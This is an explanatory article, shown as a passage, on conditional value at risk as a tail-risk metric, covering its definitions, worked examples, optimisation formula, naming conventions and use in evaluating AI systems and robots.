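# Conditional value at risk as a safety metric, from the average outcome to the worst case

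## What conditional value at risk measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, where banks use it to estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. Engineers and AI researchers have since adopted it for systems whose rare failures matter more than their everyday performance. As the chosen share grows, CVaR approaches the plain average, and as the share shrinks, it approaches the worst case. CVaR takes more care to compute than an average, so it is worth the effort only when it distinguishes systems that have the same average or ranks systems in a different order.

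### Losses, averages and quantiles

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, with larger numbers meaning worse outcomes. It can be an amount of money lost, the distance by which a robot missed its target, or a grader's harm score for a chatbot's answer. A negative loss is a gain. Because the outcome is not known in advance, an evaluator has to summarise a distribution, which consists of the possible losses and their probabilities.

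Suppose an evaluator runs a system 20 times and counts every run as equally likely. Sixteen runs lose nothing, and the other four lose 1, 2, 5 and 12.

| Loss | Runs with this loss | Share of runs losing this much or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 1 | 100% |

The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Here the losses add up to 20 over 20 runs, so the mean is 1. A steady system that lost exactly 1 on every run would have the same mean, though few people would treat the two as interchangeable. The uneven system usually does no harm but occasionally does twelve times as much damage as the steady one. Averaging lets the sixteen runs without losses offset the bad one, whether or not they make up for its harm in practice.

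Good outcomes can sometimes make up for bad ones. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of the field, recommends the mean for decisions that someone repeats many times, where good average performance is the aim and fluctuations hardly matter. That reasoning doesn't apply to a Mars landing, which happens only once. A driverless car makes decisions repeatedly, but Royset argues that people may still refuse to let excellent performance on most occasions offset poor performance on others. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, a framework for measuring social harm from language models, similarly criticize AI benchmarks for mostly reporting average accuracy, win rates or aggregate bias scores.

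One way to look past the mean is to ask for a threshold. Line the outcomes up from the smallest loss to the largest and walk along until a share α of them lies behind. The loss at that point is the α-quantile. Formally, it is the smallest value z for which the probability of losing z or less is at least α. Finance has its own name for this number, value at risk or VaR, and calls α the confidence level. At α = 0.9 the VaR of the uneven system is 2, because 18 of the 20 runs lose 2 or less and only 17 lose 1 or less. (Any number from 2 up to just under 5 would divide the runs in the same place. The definition takes the smallest.)

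VaR is easy to explain, but it does not depend on how large the losses past the threshold are. If the worst run changes from 12 to 1,200, VaR at 0.9 is still 2, while even the mean rises to 60.4. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this a very serious shortcoming because VaR is only a lower bound on the losses in the tail, with "a bias toward optimism" where risk management calls for caution. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, attribute the problem to a badly chosen question. VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, but anyone worried about those cases would more naturally want to know the expected loss in them.

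The defect can reverse which of two decisions looks safer. Royset compares two decisions whose losses have the same mean, −1/3, and the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Their distributions are mirror images. The first decision has a long tail of heavy losses reaching up to 1, while the second has a long tail of gains and never loses more than 1/3. VaR at 0.8 is 0.106 for the first and 0.122 for the second, so anyone minimising VaR would choose the first. CVaR at 0.8 is much higher for the first, at 0.404 against 0.230, so anyone minimising CVaR would choose the second. Standard deviation doesn't distinguish them because it counts a surprisingly good outcome as heavily as a surprisingly bad one.

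### The average over the tail

CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles from α up to 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$$

On a plot of VaR against its level u, from 0 to 1, the curve climbs from the smallest loss to the largest. The integral is the area under the curve between α and 1, and dividing it by the width, 1 − α, gives the curve's average height over that range, which is CVaR. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, works through a case in which the loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. There, VaR at level u is 100u and CVaR is 50(1 + α). At α = 0.9, CVaR is 95, the midpoint between 90 and 100.

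For the 20 runs the curve is a staircase, and each run is a step 0.05 wide. The stretch from 0.9 to 1 holds two steps, at heights 5 and 12, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9} = \frac{0.05 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 12}{0.1} = \frac{5+12}{2} = 8.5$$

The steady system, which loses 1 every time, has a CVaR of 1 at every level. The two systems have equal means, but their tail averages differ by a factor of 8.5. If the other system's worst run had lost 1,200, its CVaR at 0.9 would have been 602.5.

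Levels that do not fall neatly between runs need a little more work. At α = 0.88 the tail share is 12%, and 12% of 20 runs is 2.4 runs. The tail therefore holds the two worst runs whole and four-tenths of the run that lost 2:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.88} = \frac{12 + 5 + 0.4 \times 2}{2.4} \approx 7.42$$

The tail can include four-tenths of a run because the cut can fall partway through a step of the staircase. The step at height 2 spans the levels from 0.85 to 0.90, so a cut at 0.88 leaves 0.02 of the step's 0.05 width, or four-tenths, on the tail side.

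### Splitting the run at the threshold

A common shortcut avoids fractions of a run by finding VaR first and then averaging every loss at or above it. Abhishek and colleagues write their main statistic this way, at α = 0.95. The shortcut is exact for a smooth distribution, because the probability of a loss exactly equal to VaR is zero, but it can be wrong with a finite number of runs. In the example at α = 0.9, the losses at or above VaR are 2, 5 and 12. Their mean is 6.33, well below the correct CVaR of 8.5. The shortcut averages three runs, which are the worst 15% of the total, instead of the worst 10%, so it gives the CVaR for α = 0.85.

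Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR does not fix the problem. It gives the correct value at α = 0.9, but at α = 0.88 it gives 8.5 instead of 7.42. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the two versions "lower" and "upper" CVaR and prove that the true value never falls outside the range between them. When a loss exactly equal to VaR has positive probability and α splits that probability, the true value lies strictly between the two.

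Their general definition splits the lump. Write F(z) for the probability of losing z or less. Rockafellar and Uryasev take the graph of F, discard everything below height α, and stretch what remains so that it again runs from 0 to 1. The result is a proper distribution in its own right, made of exactly the worst 1 − α of the original probability, and CVaR is its mean. The calculation then reduces to a weighted average of VaR and upper CVaR:

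$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{+}_\alpha, \qquad \lambda = \frac{F(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here CVaR⁺ is the mean of the losses strictly above VaR, and λ is the fraction of the tail that the threshold value itself takes up. At α = 0.88 in the example, F(2) is 0.90, so λ is 0.02/0.12, or one-sixth. CVaR is then one-sixth of 2 plus five-sixths of 8.5, which is again 7.42. At α = 0.9, λ is zero and the run that lost 2 does not count toward CVaR. If no loss above VaR is possible, CVaR⁺ does not exist, and CVaR equals VaR, the largest possible loss.

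Kisiala gives an example in which a single loss has a much larger probability. A loss of 800 has probability 0.18, losses of 900 and 1,000 have probability 0.01 each, and all other losses are smaller than 800. The worst 5% consists of the losses of 900 and 1,000 plus 0.03 of the 0.18 probability at 800, and its average is 860. Averaging all losses of 800 or more gives 815, and averaging only those above 800 gives 950.

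Averaging the losses at or above VaR, or only those above it, can give a different result from CVaR, and the size of the difference depends on how many losses exactly equal VaR. Abhishek and colleagues score each model on 901 prompts. If all the scores differ, averaging the losses at or above VaR covers 46 prompts where the exact tail holds 45.05, which is a trivial difference. The difference can be much larger in a pass/fail test, where many losses are equal. Suppose a system fails in 2% of runs, a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, and α is 0.95. VaR is then 0. Averaging the losses at or above 0 includes every run and returns the mean, 0.02, while averaging only the losses above 0 returns 1. CVaR is 0.4, because failures fill two of the worst five percentage points.

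The shortcuts can also jump as α changes. In the 20 runs, the mean of losses at or above VaR stays at 6.33 for every α above 0.85 up to 0.90, then jumps to 8.5, whereas CVaR rises continuously between those two values. Lower and upper CVaR can also violate coherence, a set of consistency requirements for risk measures that CVaR always satisfies.

### The minimisation formula

CVaR owes much of its popularity to a formula from 2000. In that year Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to get CVaR by minimising over a single number t:

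$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,\,0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

L is the loss and E is the mean. The term max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

In Royset's financial reading of the formula, t is the money a firm sets aside now against a future cost. This reserve is a certain expense, so it counts at face value. The firm counts any cost beyond the reserve at 1/(1 − α) times face value, which is ten times at α = 0.9. CVaR is the lowest expected total the firm can achieve by choosing t.

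Raising the reserve t by one unit costs one unit and saves 1/(1 − α) units whenever the loss exceeds the reserve. The firm should therefore keep raising t until the probability that the loss exceeds it falls to 1 − α, which happens when t equals VaR. At that point, the expression equals VaR plus the average amount by which losses in the tail exceed VaR, which is the tail average.

In the example, with α = 0.9 and t = 2, only two runs overshoot, by 3 and by 10. The mean overshoot over all 20 runs is 13/20 = 0.65. Dividing by 0.1 gives 6.5, and adding t gives 8.5. No other t gives a lower total. The total is 10 at t = 0, 9 at both t = 1 and t = 6, and 8.5 everywhere from t = 2 to t = 5. VaR is the smallest t that gives the minimum, which here is 2. Ties need no separate treatment either. At α = 0.88, the same mean overshoot of 0.65, divided by 0.12 and added to 2, gives 7.42.

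The formula is most useful for choosing a design, such as a portfolio or the settings of a controller, that makes CVaR small. It lets the designer minimise over the design and t together, without working out which outcomes are in the tail. Working from the definition, the designer would have to find the threshold for each candidate and average the outcomes beyond it, and the set of outcomes in the tail would change from one candidate to the next. If the loss in every scenario is a convex function of the design (bowl-shaped, so that a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum), the combined problem is convex too. If there are finitely many scenarios and the losses are linear in the design, replacing each max with an extra variable, one per scenario, that must be at least zero and at least L − t turns the problem into a linear programme, which standard software has been able to solve quickly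 for decades.

An early talk abstract, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, reports solving a problem with 1,000 financial instruments and 20,000 scenarios in less than a minute on a 700 MHz PC. Minimising VaR over scenarios is far harder, because VaR as a function of the portfolio is neither smooth nor convex and has many local minima.

Rockafellar and Uryasev attribute this contrast to a general principle that when a problem changes slightly, the height of its minimum tends to change gradually, but the location of the minimum may jump. CVaR is the height of the lowest point on the curve, and VaR is that point's location. In the example with the flat bottom, raising α from 0.9 to 0.901 moves VaR from 2 to 5 but CVaR only from 8.5 to 8.54.

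### Origin, names and conventions

By the late 1990s essentially all banks and regulators had settled on VaR. In 1997 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath published axioms for a sensible risk measure, and VaR failed one of them. Acerbi and Tasche described the next four years as an impasse, in which practitioners knew that VaR was defective but had no workable replacement. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced a replacement, CVaR, in 2000, at first only for smooth distributions. Acerbi and Tasche started instead from the average of the worst cases in a sample, and in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002) they proved that their measure is the same as CVaR.

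This double origin gave the measure too many names. Conditional value at risk, expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile now all normally mean the average loss over exactly the worst 1 − α of probability. Acerbi and Tasche disliked the word "conditional", with some reason, because it suggests the shortcut, which is the mean loss given that the loss has reached VaR. Several similar terms refer to different quantities, as the 20 runs at α = 0.88 show.

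| Quantity | Names in use | Value at α = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over exactly the worst 12% | CVaR, expected shortfall, average value at risk, superquantile | 7.42 |
| Mean of losses at or above VaR | lower CVaR, tail conditional expectation | 6.33 |
| Mean of losses strictly above VaR | upper CVaR, mean shortfall | 8.5 |
| Mean of losses strictly above VaR, minus VaR | mean excess loss | 6.5 |

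Writers use "tail value at risk" for both of the top two rows. Rockafellar and Uryasev changed their own usage. The abstract of their 2000 paper gives mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR, but two years later they carefully distinguished all of these terms.

The symbol α causes more practical trouble than the names. In the formulas above, α is the share of outcomes left out, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the share in the tail, so their α = 0.05 refers to the same 5%. They also start from profits, where lower is worse, and negate the average to express it as a loss. Converting from their convention means reversing the sign of every outcome and replacing α with 1 − α. They call the average before negation the "tail mean", and a larger tail mean is better.

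Mixing up the conventions for α can turn a worst-case measure into something close to an ordinary average. In the 20 runs, the average over the worst 5% is 12. Someone who reads α = 0.05 as the share to leave out will average the worst 19 runs instead and get 1.05.

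## How the measure moves from the mean to the worst case

The CVaR curve plots CVaR against every level α from 0 to 1. It starts at the mean, never falls, and ends at the worst case. The two answers that came from confusing the conventions, 12 and 1.05, lie near opposite ends of this curve. How steeply it climbs depends on the distribution, and for some common kinds of score, the mean alone determines the whole curve.

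### The two ends of the curve

At α = 0, the integral in the definition covers every level and the divisor is 1, so CVaR is the whole area under the plot of VaR against its level. For the 20 runs, the area of each of the twenty steps is a loss times its probability, so the total area is the mean loss, 1.

The same argument works for any distribution with a finite mean. If we pick a level u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, VaR at level u is at most z exactly when u is at most F(z), the probability of losing z or less. This happens with probability F(z), so VaR at a random level has the same distribution as the loss, and the average height of the plot is the average loss.

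At the other end, for any number z below the worst case, the loss exceeds z with some positive probability ε. VaR is greater than z at every level above 1 − ε, so once α reaches 1 − ε, the average loss in the tail is also greater than z. That average cannot exceed the worst case, and z can be as close to the worst case as one likes, so CVaR must converge to the worst case as α approaches 1. If losses have no upper limit, z can be any number, and CVaR grows without bound. Royset therefore sets CVaR at level 0 equal to the mean and CVaR at level 1 equal to the least upper bound on the loss, which may be infinite.

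The worst case depends only on which losses are possible, however improbable they are. A normal distribution gives some probability to losses above any number, so every system with normally distributed losses has an infinite worst case, which makes the worst case useless for ranking them.

A finite worst case can also be a poor target. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) study programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. They prove a bound on how much reward a program can lose when something disturbs its environment or observations, and the bound grows with the gap between the values of its best and worst states. Raising the value of the worst state would narrow the gap, but they warn that it can make the program overly cautious and hurt its average performance. They instead constrain CVaR, a tail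 average, because it tends to the maximum as α approaches 1.

### Why the curve never falls

Multiply the definition of CVaR by 1 − α, differentiate both sides with respect to α, and rearrange. The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Raising α slightly removes the mildest losses from the tail, those at VaR. Removing below-average losses raises the tail's average, CVaR, and raises it faster when the tail is small, which is why the slope formula divides by 1 − α. The slope is never negative because no loss in the tail is smaller than VaR. It is zero only when all losses in the tail are equal, and then CVaR has already reached the worst case. CVaR therefore rises with α until that point, then stays constant.

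In the 20 runs, the curve passes through these points:

| α | Runs in the tail | Sum of their losses | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Up to α = 0.8, raising α removes only runs with no loss. The four runs with losses all stay in the tail, so their losses still sum to 20 and CVaR is 1/(1 − α). Above 0.8, runs with losses start to leave the tail, and CVaR rises more slowly than 1/(1 − α). The CVaR curve has a kink wherever VaR jumps. At α = 0.9, where VaR jumps from 2 to 5, the slope of the curve falls from 65 to 35.

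The curve reaches 12 at α = 0.95 and stays there. In a sample of n equally weighted runs, the worst run holds 1/n of the probability. Once the tail share 1 − α is 1/n or less, the tail contains only that run, and CVaR equals the sample maximum. CVaR at 0.99 from 20 runs is therefore the value of the single worst run. At that level, CVaR can differ from the sample maximum only with more than 100 runs. Even then, the sample maximum may be well below the worst outcome the system can produce, which is one of the problems of estimating a tail from few runs.

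Royset gives an example with far more outcomes, using 100,000 simulated values for the total earthquake damage in greater Vancouver over 50 years. The total is most likely below one billion Canadian dollars. VaR at 0.9 is 4.39 billion, which makes the region look fairly resilient, but CVaR at 0.9 is 28.92 billion and the largest outcome is 373 billion. The slope of CVaR at α = 0.9 is (28.92 − 4.39)/0.1, or about 245 billion per unit of α, so raising the level from 0.90 to 0.91 adds roughly 2.5 billion to CVaR. CVaR does not reach 373 billion until α is 0.99999.

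### What the mean already says about the tail

Cutting the integral at α splits the mean into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \alpha\,B_\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

Here B is the average loss over the better share α of outcomes. At α = 0.9 in the 20 runs, the better 18 runs lose a total of 3, so B is 1/6. These runs contribute 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15 to the mean, and the tail contributes 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85. The worst tenth of the runs therefore accounts for 85% of the average loss.

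If two systems have the same mean, the one with the worse tail must do better in the remaining outcomes. The uneven system's CVaR at 0.9 is 7.5 higher than the steady system's, while its mean over the other 90% of runs is 0.83 lower, a ninth as much. A small improvement across 90% of the runs is enough to keep the mean unchanged despite a large deterioration in the other 10%.

When losses cannot be negative, B is at least zero, and dropping it from the equation leaves a ceiling on CVaR:

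$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{1-\alpha}$$

If a chatbot's harm scores are never negative and average 0.002, its CVaR at α = 0.95 is at most 0.04. An evaluator who can tolerate 0.04 doesn't need to examine the tail. At α = 0.999 the upper bound is 2, which may be too high to be useful. CVaR equals the bound when all the losses fall in the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. This is true of the 20 runs up to α = 0.8, but at α = 0.9 their bound is 10 and their CVaR is 8.5.

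The ceiling can fail if gains offset losses. Royset gives the example of a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere from −8 to 2, where negative costs represent income. Its mean is −3, so the ceiling at level 0.8 would be −3/0.2 = −15, but its CVaR at that level is 1.

This pair also shows how the tail average can reverse a choice. The means are −0.25 for the first cost and −3 for the second, so the second is much lower on average. The CVaRs at α = 0.8 are 0.75 and 1, so the first is safer by that measure. The second cost's lower mean comes entirely from the better 80% of outcomes, which average −4, compared with −0.5 for the first. Whether that makes up for a slightly worse tail depends on who bears the cost. It also depends on α, since the second cost has the lower CVaR at every level below about 0.73.

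### The shape of the curve for common distributions

CVaR has an exact formula for many standard distributions. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives a collection of these formulas, mostly by integrating the quantile function. Four cases cover most of the behaviour an evaluator is likely to meet.

If the uniform losses in the earlier example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the CVaR at level α is (1 + α)/2. It rises linearly from the mean of 1/2 at α = 0 to the worst case of 1 as α approaches 1.

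An exponential distribution describes losses that are usually small and become steadily less likely as they grow, with no upper limit. If its mean is m, VaR is −m ln(1 − α), and averaging over the tail adds exactly m:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = m\,\bigl(1-\ln(1-\alpha)\bigr)$$

At α = 0.95 that is about 4m. Each time the tail share shrinks by a factor of ten, CVaR rises by 2.3m.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR is

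$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}$$

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is that distribution's density. The multiplier of σ is 1.75 at α = 0.9, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99.

The Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. Its tail index a controls how fast large losses become rare, because doubling a threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2 to the power a. When a is greater than 1,

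$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{(1-\alpha)^{1/a}}$$

When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and so is CVaR at every level, although VaR stays finite. Any finite sample still has a finite average, so an evaluator would see only estimates that tend to keep growing as more runs come in. As a falls toward 1 from above, the formula approaches mean/(1 − α), the ceiling from the split of the mean. With a = 1.1, CVaR at 0.95 is already 15 times the mean, and the ceiling is 20 times the mean.

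The table sets all four means to 1.

| α | Uniform from 0 to 2 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Exponential | Pareto, tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 3.16 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 3.06 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 3.67 | 5.61 | 10.00 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.37 | 7.91 | 31.62 |
| Worst case | 2 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

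The Pareto losses have a slightly lower CVaR than the exponential losses at α = 0.9, but nearly twice the CVaR at 0.99. The normal and exponential distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, yet their CVaRs differ by 30% at 0.95. Standard deviation can't be used to compare the Pareto distribution with the others because it is infinite at a tail index of 2, while CVaR is finite at every level below 1.

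The gap between VaR and CVaR explains these shapes. For uniform losses it shrinks to zero as α rises. For exponential losses it is constant at m, and for Pareto losses it is VaR/(a − 1), which grows in proportion to VaR. Norton and colleagues also cover the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold is a linear function of that threshold. One shape parameter determines whether the line falls, stays level or rises, and CVaR is infinite once the parameter reaches 1. Without knowing the shape parameter, one can infer little from VaR about the losses beyond it.

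CVaR can approach a finite worst case slowly. The first of the two mirror-image decisions from Royset's survey has losses that become rarer toward their maximum of 1, and its CVaR is 1 − (4/3)√(1 − α). Halving the distance between CVaR and the worst case requires shrinking the tail share, 1 − α, to a quarter of its previous value. At α = 0.99, CVaR is 0.87.

These formulas also show when the tail average is redundant. Exponential CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean at each level, so two systems with exponential losses rank the same by either statistic. The same is true of Pareto losses with equal tail indices above 1 and of normal losses with equal standard deviations. The tail average can change a ranking only when the systems differ in spread or shape, so an evaluator who assumes they share both will get the same ranking as from the mean.

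### The highest mean an adversary can produce

CVaR has a second reading that does not mention tails. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, subject to one rule, which is that no outcome may become more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it was. CVaR at level α is the highest mean loss the adversary can produce. If outcome i has loss L and probability p, and q is its new probability, then

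$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{1-\alpha}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The adversary's best plan is to raise the worst outcome's probability as far as the rule allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, leaving zero for every other outcome. Each of the 20 runs starts with probability 0.05, and at α = 0.9 the cap is ten times that, or 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on the loss of 12 and 0.5 on the loss of 5, for a mean of 8.5. At α = 0.88 the cap is 0.417, so the adversary puts a total of 0.833 on the two worst runs and the remaining 0.167 on the run that lost 2, for a mean of 7.42. The tail average uses the same weights, including the one for the fractional run.

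At α = 0 the permitted factor is 1, so the adversary can change nothing and the result is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1 the factor grows without bound, and the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. Raising α only loosens the rule, which also shows that the curve cannot fall.

Royset illustrates the equivalence with two characters. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he compares tail averages. Ms. Ambiguous is not averse to risk but distrusts the probabilities, so she compares means calculated with the worst set of probabilities the rule permits. The two always agree, so doubt about the test conditions can be reason enough to use CVaR, even for someone who cares no more about large losses than their size warrants.

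CVaR gives an evaluator a limited guarantee about deployment. Suppose testers score a chatbot on a set of prompts, and real users send the same kinds of prompts in different proportions. As long as no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in the test, the mean loss in use will not exceed the test CVaR at 0.95. The guarantee assumes that the loss on each prompt stays the same. It also covers only prompts that were in the test, because a prompt with a test frequency of zero must stay at zero under the 20-times limit. A failure that the test set could not elicit does not affect the test mean or the test CVaR at any level.

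The permitted factor can also cover more than one source of doubt. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) use the example of a taxi navigation system that does not know how congested the city is at the start of a day, and that would face chance delays from red lights and pedestrian crossings even if it did. They prove that CVaR of the total result equals the worst mean an adversary can produce by changing both the beliefs about the city and the probabilities of delays along the route, provided the factors multiply to no more than 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.95 this limit is 20, so the adversary could make a congested city four times as likely and an unlucky run of lights within it five times as likely. Some earlier methods averaged over the chance delays first and guarded only against a congested city.

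### Tests scored pass or fail

Many AI benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong. With a failure again counted as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the mean is the failure rate p. If p is smaller than the tail share, the tail contains every failure, plus enough passes to fill it. If p is larger, the tail consists entirely of failures. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

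At α = 0.95, the CVaR of a system that fails less than 5% of the time is 20 times its failure rate, so CVaR ranks these systems exactly as the mean does. Failure rates of 1% and 3%, for example, give CVaRs of 0.2 and 0.6. Every system that fails more than 5% of the time has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR doesn't distinguish a failure rate of 6% from one of 40%, though the mean does. Changing α doesn't help, because the failure rate p determines CVaR at every α. The worst case is even less informative, since it is 1 for any system that can fail.

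It would be natural to blame the crude scoring and expect graded losses to cure the problem. They do so only if failures are common enough. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a general result under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". In terms of losses, let ℓ be the smallest possible loss, the one that comes with a perfect result, and count anything worse than ℓ as a failure of some degree. If failures have a total probability below the tail share, then

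$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]-\alpha\,\ell}{1-\alpha}$$

The formula follows from the split of the mean. The better share α of outcomes contains only perfect results, so its average loss is ℓ, and we can then solve for CVaR. If a perfect result has a loss of zero, CVaR equals mean/(1 − α), which is its upper bound.

Suppose one system fails in 4% of runs with a loss of 1 each time, and another fails in 1% of runs with a loss of 4. Both have a mean loss of 0.04. Both also have a CVaR of 0.8 at α = 0.95, which averages the worst 5% of runs, even though the second system's failures are four times as severe. That 5% includes all the failures of either system, so the CVaR is just the mean loss divided by 0.05. At α = 0.99, which averages the worst 1%, the CVaRs are 1 and 4. CVaR distinguishes the two systems only when the tail share is below 4%, the failure rate of the first system.

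Bourigault and colleagues had language models answer questions and then review their own answers over several calls, and looked at the worst 10% of runs on each question. For each question, they worked out how to divide a budget of model calls to estimate CVaR most accurately and how to divide it to estimate the mean, then measured the distance between the two divisions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, the median distance was 0.000, and the distance was exactly zero on roughly half the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam where imperfect results were more frequent, the medians ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. So whether the tail needed separate treatment depended on the task, even with the same tail share.

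Their FinQA experiment also avoided marking answers as simply right or wrong, because "binary correctness would collapse magnitude". They scored each answer by its relative numerical error. If the correct figure is 100, an answer of 150 has a loss of about 0.33, and an answer they could not parse has a loss of 1. They forgave errors of up to half a percent and answers off by a factor of exactly 100, since these usually come from confusing a percentage with a fraction.

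Adding CVaR to a right-or-wrong benchmark therefore provides no information beyond accuracy. It does provide new information if the evaluator grades how bad each failure is and chooses a tail share smaller than the failure rate. The second condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. For a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, CVaR at 0.95 is 20 times the mean, however carefully the evaluator grades the failures. The evaluator can also change what counts as one outcome. If the unit is a day's work of 100 tasks and the loss is the number of failures that day, CVaR can distinguish a system whose failures cluster from one whose failures are spread evenly, even though every task is still marked right or wrong.

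### Which tail share averages to a given loss

So far the evaluator has chosen a tail share and calculated its average loss. Often a regulator or an engineer first specifies a loss that is too high, and the evaluator then finds the share of worst outcomes whose average equals it. This share is the buffered probability of exceedance, the value of 1 − α at which CVaR equals the given loss x. CVaR rises continuously from the mean to the worst case as α increases, so each x between them corresponds to exactly one share.

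In the 20 runs, the worst 20% of losses average 5, so the buffered probability at x = 5 is 20%. At x = 10 it is 7%, because the worst run plus four-tenths of the next one averages 10. The plain probability of losing more than 10 is only 5%. The buffered probability is higher because losses above x average more than x, so some smaller losses can be included before the average falls to x. It also depends on how large the worst losses are. If the worst run had lost 24 instead of 12, the plain probability would still be 5%, but the buffered probability would rise from 7% to 15.6%.

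How far apart the two probabilities are depends on the tail. Norton and colleagues show that for exponential losses the buffered probability is always e, about 2.72, times the plain one, for any x above the mean. For Pareto losses the ratio is (a/(a − 1)) to the power a, which is 4 when the tail index is 2 and about 14 when it is 1.1. They also give a formula that works for any distribution:

$$\text{buffered probability at } x = \min_{t<x}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,\,0)]}{x-t}$$

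At x = 10 in the 20 runs, the minimum is at t = 5. Only the worst run exceeds 5, by 7, so the mean overshoot is 7/20 = 0.35. Dividing by x − t = 5 gives a buffered probability of 7%. When losses cannot be negative, setting t = 0 gives mean/x, which is 10% here. By Markov's inequality, the plain probability can never exceed mean/x. The buffered probability always lies between the plain probability and mean/x. The ceiling on CVaR is the same inequality with loss and probability exchanged.

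Rockafellar and Royset introduced the buffered failure probability in 2010 for the design of structures. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) gives an example where it is 0.121, meaning that the average of the worst 12.1% of outcomes is exactly at the point of failure. The buffered probability is more conservative than the plain failure probability, so a design that keeps the buffered probability within a limit also keeps the plain one within it. The buffered probability is also easier to optimise, since standard methods apply to it directly.

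*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) adds that a decision-maker may have no clear use for an average loss, which is another reason to invert CVaR. It also notes that the inversion takes some care where the inverse is discontinuous. This happens at the maximum of the 20 runs, where every tail share up to 5% has an average of 12, so a convention has to settle which share to report.

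Fixing the loss threshold x instead of the level α can also make a ranking less dependent on assumptions. Suppose the candidates' losses all have the same shape and differ only in mean μ and spread σ. Then CVaR is μ + σc(α), where the multiplier c depends on the shape. Setting this equal to x gives c(α) = (x − μ)/σ, so the candidate with the largest (x − μ)/σ has the smallest buffered probability, whatever the shape. Norton and colleagues apply this to investment and find that, for a fixed loss threshold, the same portfolio is best under normal, logistic, Laplace and Student-t returns. If α is fixed instead, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR depends on which of those distributions the analyst assumed.

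## Certifying a robot: which summary of risk is reasonable

A regulator who wants to limit risk must first decide how to reduce a distribution of losses to one number. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) frames that decision using an imaginary Robot Certification Agency. Before an owner may operate a robot, the agency demands a deposit it considers large enough to cover the robot's costs. For a driverless car travelling between two cities, the costs might include fuel, time, wear and crashes. The robot's risk is the size of the deposit. Majumdar and Pavone require every cost to be expressed in money, which gives the deposit a concrete meaning.

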